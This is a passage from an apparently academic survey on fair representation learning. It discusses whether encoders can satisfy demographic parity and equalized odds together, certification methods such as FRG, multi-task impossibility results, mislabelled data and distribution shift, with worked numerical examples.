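In practice, a check passes when the difference it measures is within a tolerance τ. If the m directions are orthonormal, the part of δ that they cover has length at most √m·τ. With 25 checks and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 0.05, so an MMD above 0.05 means that the groups differ in some way that none of the 25 checks covers.

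These results apply to a list of checks fixed in advance. A trained probe is stronger because it searches for the direction in which the groups differ. Matsui Smola and Smola compared the two on the original records. With a general-purpose list, ordered by how much the data vary in each direction, they needed 12 checks on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on the Californian census data to leave only 10% of the squared MMD unexplained. A single check built from the measured difference between the groups left 0.6%, 1.7% and 4.2% respectively, which is no more than sampling noise. An auditor should therefore train probes, including flexible ones, on the representation instead of relying on a standard checklist.

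### Guarantees for every predictor

A probe gives a lower limit on what leaks, but a regulator needs an upper limit. An upper limit is easier to get if Z takes only a few values, because the worst predictor is then easy to identify. It approves exactly the values that are more common in one group, and its selection gap is the sum of those differences in share. A developer can estimate each share from a sample and attach a confidence limit, without training an adversary. FARE uses representations of this kind to certify upper limits. According to *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, these limits hold reliably but are loose, often several times larger than the limit the developer wanted.

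That paper's own method, FRG, lets the developer choose the limit ε on the selection gap and the probability δ of exceeding it. Its main version covers overall matching:

1. Set aside 10% of the training data.
2. On the other 90%, train an encoder that is likely to pass the test in step 4.
3. Train an adversary to guess the group from the encoder's output.
4. Apply the adversary to the people set aside, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the gap between the shares of each group that it labels positive.
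5. Release the encoder if this limit is at most ε. Otherwise report that no solution was found.

The developer runs the test only once, because if they kept trying encoders on the same people, a bad one would eventually pass by chance. The confidence limit also makes small values of ε hard to certify. Suppose the test set has 1,000 people from each group and the adversary labels about half of them positive. The measured gap has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and with δ = 0.1 the upper limit is about 3.7 points above the measured gap. To certify ε = 0.05, the measured gap must be below 1.3 points.

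In tests on three datasets, with 20 training sets each and δ = 0.1, FRG stayed within ε in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Several earlier methods, including CFAIR and the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, stayed within ε on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. With only 20 runs, however, the true failure rate could still be above 25% if two runs fail.

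The more serious limitation is that the proof assumes an optimal adversary, but the experiments use a trained one. The confidence limit correctly describes how this adversary would do on new people, but a better adversary might find a larger gap. The paper mentions bounds that need no adversary but finds them too loose to be useful.

A certificate for the selection gap, combined with the error-rate certificates described earlier, limits how useful the representation can be. On the original Adult data, where the base-rate gap is 0.199, certifying that the selection gap and the error-rate gaps are each at most 0.05 would also certify that no decision made from Z has a signal above 0.10/0.199 ≈ 0.50.

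### Close to both conditions

The loss of label information is proved, but these studies don't show it happening in training because none of them trained an encoder with both penalties at once. Some of their results come close to meeting both conditions, and we can compare those with the bound.

Matsui Smola and Smola made that comparison with an adversarial encoder, a variational encoder with an MMD penalty, and the prototype method. They trained each on Adult, COMPAS and the Californian census data over a range of weights, penalizing only overall mismatch. They then fitted a logistic regression to each encoder's features and plotted the regression's signal against the sum of its selection gap and the larger of its two error-rate gaps. Every point lay below the theorem's upper limit.

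They warn that this is not evidence for the theorem. The inequality is an arithmetic fact about rates that holds on any set of rows, so no point could have been above the line. The same is true of Parikh and colleagues' finding that the groups' summed error rates never fell below Zhao and Gordon's bound in 2,040 evaluations. Most points in the plot were well below the line, though, so these encoders had much more mismatch than their signal required.

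Matsui Smola and Smola also measured how much label information the features had kept by running their linear program on scores from each encoder. At each method's best setting, the program reached 93% to 98% of the signal available from the original records on Adult, and about 98% or more on the other two datasets. The program's decision rules use the group, so these results are evidence only that the features kept the label information, not that they had lost the group. Matsui Smola and Smola say the results are not evidence about the theorem either.

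The X-ray results are not an exception to this, even though strong overall matching on edema reduced both gaps and barely changed the AUROC. By the identity from the kernel proof, the selection gap is a weighted average of the gaps within the two classes plus Δp times the signal. Here Δp is 0.104, and an AUROC of about 0.83 corresponds to a signal of about 0.5 if the scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread. Their product is then about 0.052, and subtracting it from the selection gap gives the weighted average gap within the classes.

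| Weight on overall matching | AUROC | Selection gap | Selection gap minus 0.052 | Measured equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.009 | −0.043 | 0.048 |

The estimates are close to the measured gaps, which are absolute values. Ordinary training had added differences between men and women with the same diagnosis, and the penalty removed these first, narrowing both gaps with little loss of accuracy. Once the selection gap fell below 0.052, the encoder could reduce it further only by creating differences within the classes in the opposite direction. At the highest weight, the two gaps add up to 0.057, close to the 0.052 that a signal of 0.5 requires. If a developer forced the total down to 0.01, the signal could be at most 0.10. Accuracy stayed high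 because the base-rate gap is small and the encoder stopped well short of matching the groups both overall and within each class.

On Adult, one set of decisions came close to meeting both criteria. It used overall matching and the usual threshold of 0.5, and it had a selection gap of 0.01 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.06. With a threshold chosen to separate the classes well, the gaps were 0.04 and 0.40. Accuracy was also higher at the 0.5 threshold, at 0.78 compared with 0.69. But few people's scores reached 0.5, so the model predicted a low income for almost everyone. Predicting a low income for everyone would have given an accuracy of about 0.77.

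## Whether both conditions should be demanded

When base rates differ, a representation that matches the groups both overall and within each outcome class carries no information about the label. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that this "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". Besides the theorem, that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The developer doesn't know who will use the data or for what, so the guarantee has to lie in Z.
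2. Fair features have to match both overall and within each outcome class.
3. The recorded label is the right thing to predict.
4. The training data and the people scored later come from the same distribution.

### Unknown users

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, describe a company that sells records of people's online behaviour. Buyers could use the records to predict loan defaults, sexual orientation or political views, and the company doesn't know their plans or trust them. It can't inspect every buyer's model, so any protection has to be built into the data.

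Many developers, such as a bank building its own loan model, know the task and can constrain the decision instead of the features. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to adjust a finished predictor to satisfy equalized odds without retraining it. For a yes/no prediction and two groups, the adjustment consists of four approval probabilities, one for each combination of prediction and group. A small linear program finds the probabilities that make the decisions most accurate while satisfying equalized odds.

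Φ₁ marks 65% of repayers and 15% of non-repayers in group a, and 80% and 30% in group b, so lending to everyone it marks violates equalized odds. In group a, the best adjustment approves everyone marked and a random 13% of the unmarked. In group b, it approves a random 87% of those marked. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.26, and the overall error rate rises only from 0.27 to 0.28. Φ₁ itself still differs between the groups within each class. Parikh and colleagues point out that matching the representation is sufficient but not necessary for a fair decision, and they suggest adjusting thresholds instead when the features themselves don't need to match.

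This adjustment requires repayment records for the task and the group of every applicant, and it covers only one decision by a cooperative bank. It doesn't help the company that sells records to strangers. But when the task is known and the users are trusted, the first premise is false, and the theorem doesn't prevent a bank from satisfying equalized odds if that is the only condition it wants.

Even for the company, a guarantee in Z has limits. Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, prove that no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and also allow perfect accuracy on both. The result has four conditions:

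- Both tasks concern the same population.
- Both groups are present in it.
- The two outcomes are neither identical nor exact opposites.
- The base rates differ between the groups for at least one outcome.

Suppose a phone company wants to predict who will keep up a contract, and that in both groups 80% of people who repay loans and 20% of those who don't keep up their contracts. A perfect predictor of contract-keeping then has equal error rates across the groups when we judge it on repayment. But a perfect predictor of repayment has unequal error rates when we judge it on contracts, because 480 of the 560 people who keep their contracts in group a repay loans (86%), compared with 240 of 380 in group b (63%). If Z allows perfect prediction of both outcomes, the phone company can use the repayment predictor for its contracts and violate equalized odds.

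The general proof uses Bayes' rule. Let q_g be the share of group g with the second outcome. Let t be the share of people with the second outcome who also have the first, and u the same share among people without the second outcome. If a perfect predictor of the first outcome satisfies equalized odds for the second, t and u are the same in both groups. Among people with the first outcome, the odds of having the second are then

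$$\frac{q_g}{1-q_g}\cdot\frac{t}{u},$$

and among people without the first outcome they are the same expression with (1 − t)/(1 − u) in place of t/u. Equalized odds in the other direction requires both odds to be equal across the groups. If q_a and q_b differ, this is possible only when t = 1 and u = 0, so that the outcomes are identical, or when t = 0 and u = 1, so that they are opposites. If q_a and q_b are equal, the first outcome is also equally common in both groups, which contradicts the last condition.

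The result rules out only perfect accuracy on both tasks. Lechner and Ben-David leave open how accurate a representation could be on both if it allowed some errors. Overall matching avoids the conflict between tasks because it doesn't depend on the outcome, but it does depend on the population. Lechner and Ben-David also prove that for any representation that isn't constant, some population of applicants would allow a selection gap above 0.9. The first premise is therefore most plausible for a data seller who doesn't know the buyers, which is also the case where a developer can promise the least.

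### Demanding both conditions at once

Matsui Smola and Smola hold that fair features must meet both conditions because every model built on Z should be fair too. Meeting only one condition leaves room for abuse. Φ₄ matches the groups overall, but everyone with Z = 1 in group a repays and nobody with Z = 1 in group b does. A hostile bank could lend only to people with Z = 1. It would approve 30% of each group, but half of the repayers in group a and none of those in group b. Shen and colleagues say people often wrongly believe that features without group information make predictions fair by every definition.

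Shen and colleagues propose a different pair of requirements: overall matching, plus features that predict the outcome well. If Z meets both exactly, every predictor on Z satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, and if it nearly meets them, the violations are small. Tasks that Z predicts badly get no such guarantee, but Shen and colleagues think few people would deploy such inaccurate predictions. A hostile user, however, may not care about accuracy. The guarantee also weakens as the base-rate gap grows, because exact overall matching then rules out accurate prediction. In the running example, Φ₄ keeps as much label information as overall matching allows, but still lets a bank approve every repayer in one group and only half in the other.

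The main objection to demanding both conditions is that they express different ideas of fairness, and someone who holds one may have good reason to reject the other. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity on two grounds. First, a bank can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, which may happen without bad intent if the bank has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, while equalized odds always allows one. Equalized odds also gives the bank a reason to collect better data, because it requires the bank to lower its accuracy in the easier-to-predict group to match the other.

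Lechner and colleagues give the example of a court that convicts every criminal and nobody else. Such a court could hardly be unfair, even if conviction rates differed between groups. On this view, overall matching isn't a fairness requirement, so its conflict with within-class matching isn't a problem for fairness.

Demanding more conditions would not let a developer satisfy every criterion for every user. Lechner and Ben-David prove this for predictive parity, which requires people with the same decision to have the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups. Any representation allows a bank to approve everyone, and approving everyone violates predictive parity whenever base rates differ. A developer who wants a guarantee for all users therefore has to choose among the criteria even without the theorem.

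The theorem is also better evidence against demanding both criteria than against learning representations. When base rates differ, even a single yes/no decision that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds is uninformative, so replacing encoders with another technique, such as group thresholds, would not help a regulator who demanded both. Shen and colleagues likewise attribute the trade-off they prove to the fairness criteria, not to representations.

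### Recorded and true outcomes

Labels can be wrong more often for one group than for another. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the example of an employer that trains a model on a biased manager's résumé scores. In the paper's model of mislabelling, a fixed share of the truly positive people in one group have a negative label.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each group are qualified, but the manager recorded 40% of group b's qualified people as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 0.5 in group a and 0.3 in group b. An encoder that somehow set Z = 1 for exactly the qualified people would mark 500 people in each group, so Z would match overall. Among people recorded as unqualified, it would mark none of the 500 in group a and 200 of the 700 in group b, or 29%, so within-class matching would fail. A developer who demanded both conditions on the recorded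 labels would therefore reject an encoder that identifies every qualified person correctly.

The representations that the developer would accept are also useless. They are independent of the recorded label because the recorded base rates differ. If the manager's mistakes fell at random on qualified people in group b, the representations are independent of the true outcome too. The recorded positives are then a random sample of the qualified people in group b, so Z has the same distribution among the qualified people as in the whole group.

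People missing from the data cause the opposite problem. Suppose all the labels are right, but half of group b's qualified people are absent, perhaps because they found other jobs. The table compares the two errors with the running example, in which the base rates really differ. In each row, Z is the true outcome.

| Why group b's recorded base rate is lower | Recorded base rate, a / b | Z = 1 overall, a / b | Z = 1 among recorded negatives, a / b |
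|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of its positives have a negative label | 50% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 0% / 29% |
| Half of its positives are missing | 50% / 33% | 50% / 33% | 0% / 0% |
| Its members really have fewer positive outcomes | 60% / 30% | 60% / 30% | 0% / 0% |

Recorded base rates can differ between groups because of mislabelling, people missing from the data, or real differences. In each case the true outcome meets only one of the two conditions. It violates within-class matching when the cause is mislabelling, and overall matching in the other two cases. A developer therefore has to know why the recorded rates differ before choosing a condition. The joint statistics of predictions, groups and labels aren't enough to determine this, because, as Hardt and colleagues show, situations that call for different notions of fairness can produce the same statistics.

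In the mislabelled data, every recorded positive in both groups has Z = 1, so the true label Z satisfies *equal opportunity*, the half of equalized odds that requires equal true-positive rates. Blum and Stangl prove that the most accurate classifier under this requirement on the biased data is also the most accurate on the true labels, provided that the true base rates are equal, the groups are equally predictable, the labels are not too noisy and the mislabelled group is not too large.

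For instance, suppose the manager mislabels 60% of the 500 qualified people in group b, so that only 200 have a positive record. Rejecting everyone in group b contradicts those 200 records, while accepting the qualified people contradicts the other 300, so ordinary training would reject the whole group. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejected all of group b must also reject every qualified person in group a, which contradicts 700 records in total. Accepting the qualified people in both groups contradicts only 300.

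Blum and Stangl count demographic parity among the requirements that fail under mislabelling, but their numbers are for a case where people are missing from the data. If only the labels are wrong, selecting people by their true outcome still selects 50% of each group, as in the first row of the table. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) gives conditions on the bias under which the best classifier that satisfies parity on the biased data is also the best one for the true data.

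A defender of the recorded label can reply that all these recoveries assume equal true base rates. Blum and Stangl accept that this is unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that some crimes are about equally common across groups whose arrest rates differ greatly. Where such evidence exists, the third premise fails. Without such evidence, a developer who blamed the whole gap on bad labels might erase a real difference, such as a disease that is more common in one group.

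### Training data and deployment

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when removing group information could improve predictions. They divide each record into features that the condition causes, such as a skin lesion, and features that the group causes, such as skin colour. Matching is *effective* if it removes group information that ordinary training would keep, and *harmless* if it loses nothing useful at test time. They prove that overall matching can't be both when training and test data have the same distribution:

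1. Ordinary training keeps group features only if they help to predict the label in the training data.
2. So matching is effective only if group features are useful in the training data.
3. Matching is harmless only if group features are useless in the test data.
4. If the two distributions are the same, the features can't be useful in one and useless in the other.

The first step assumes unlimited data and an ordinary model that keeps no irrelevant information. Real encoders keep some, and Parikh and colleagues found that part of it could be removed with little loss in performance. The weaker claim that a matching requirement can't raise the best achievable accuracy on unchanged data needs neither assumption, because the requirement only narrows the choice of encoders. It could still help a model trained on too little data, as Jones and colleagues note.

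The experiments used X-rays, skin images and eye scans from five datasets, in eleven combinations of dataset and characteristic, such as sex or age. When the training and test data came from the same source, using adversarial training to match the groups' overall representations left accuracy about the same or lowered it in both groups. In further experiments, half of one group's positive training cases were blurred, deleted or labelled negative, while the test data were left unaltered.

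Matching improved accuracy for the altered group only when the images were blurred and the group was easy to recognise from them. It helped little when cases were missing or mislabelled, and a within-class method showed the same trends. The mislabelling result is a reason for caution about the résumé example, where overall matching allows a representation equal to the true outcome but also allows many others, and the prediction loss is still lower when predictions agree with the wrong labels.

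If only the base rates change after training, a representation that met both conditions stays useless, because Z still has the same distribution in all four combinations of outcome and group. But the change does affect which conditions are worth demanding in training. Suppose the training data have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, but the people the bank will score have equal base rates, and records within each class look the same as before. Φ₂ will then match the groups both overall and within each class, and its predictions will be useful. In the training data, Φ₂ fails overall matching by 18 percentage points, so a developer who demanded both conditions there would reject an encoder that meets both for the people the bank will score.

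### Choosing a condition

Parikh and colleagues argue that developers should limit the group information an encoder keeps to the smallest amount needed for accurate, robust and fair prediction, rather than remove all of it or ignore it. They see no reason to prefer overall matching to within-class matching, and they advise against overall matching unless the base rates are nearly equal. Within-class matching reduced accuracy less in their experiments, and it still holds when base rates change. They make an exception for adapting a model to a new setting without labels, since within-class matching requires them.

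Their standard works well when the outcome is a disease and a missed diagnosis is the main harm. It is harder to apply when injustice has determined how much group information accurate prediction needs. Suppose lenders refused credit to group b for decades, and its members now have too little savings to keep paying if they lose a job. Unlike the manager's résumé scores, the records are accurate, and 30% of group b would repay. A perfect predictor would refuse 70% of group b and only 40% of group a, so the old refusals lead to new ones. Someone who thinks lenders should help undo this has a reason to want overall matching, which gives both groups the same access to loans regardless of the records.

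Overall matching is a blunt way to do it. If the bank lends to 45% of each group, some loans in group b must go to people who will default, which can leave them worse off. Matching also doesn't determine who gets the loans, as the example of the hostile bank using Φ₄ showed. A regulator who trusts the bank could set the selection rates directly and let it use the full records to find the people most likely to repay in each group. The case for building parity into the features is therefore strongest when the user isn't trusted, which returns to the first premise.

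A disease may be more common in one group for physiological reasons or because of past inequality in health care, and Jones and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in each field. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that a criminal court might care most about equalizing its error rates, and an employer about equalizing its selection rates. They compare the difference between the groups to a budget that a designer can divide between predictive signal and fairness criteria, and they warn against using it up on criteria that matter little in the application.
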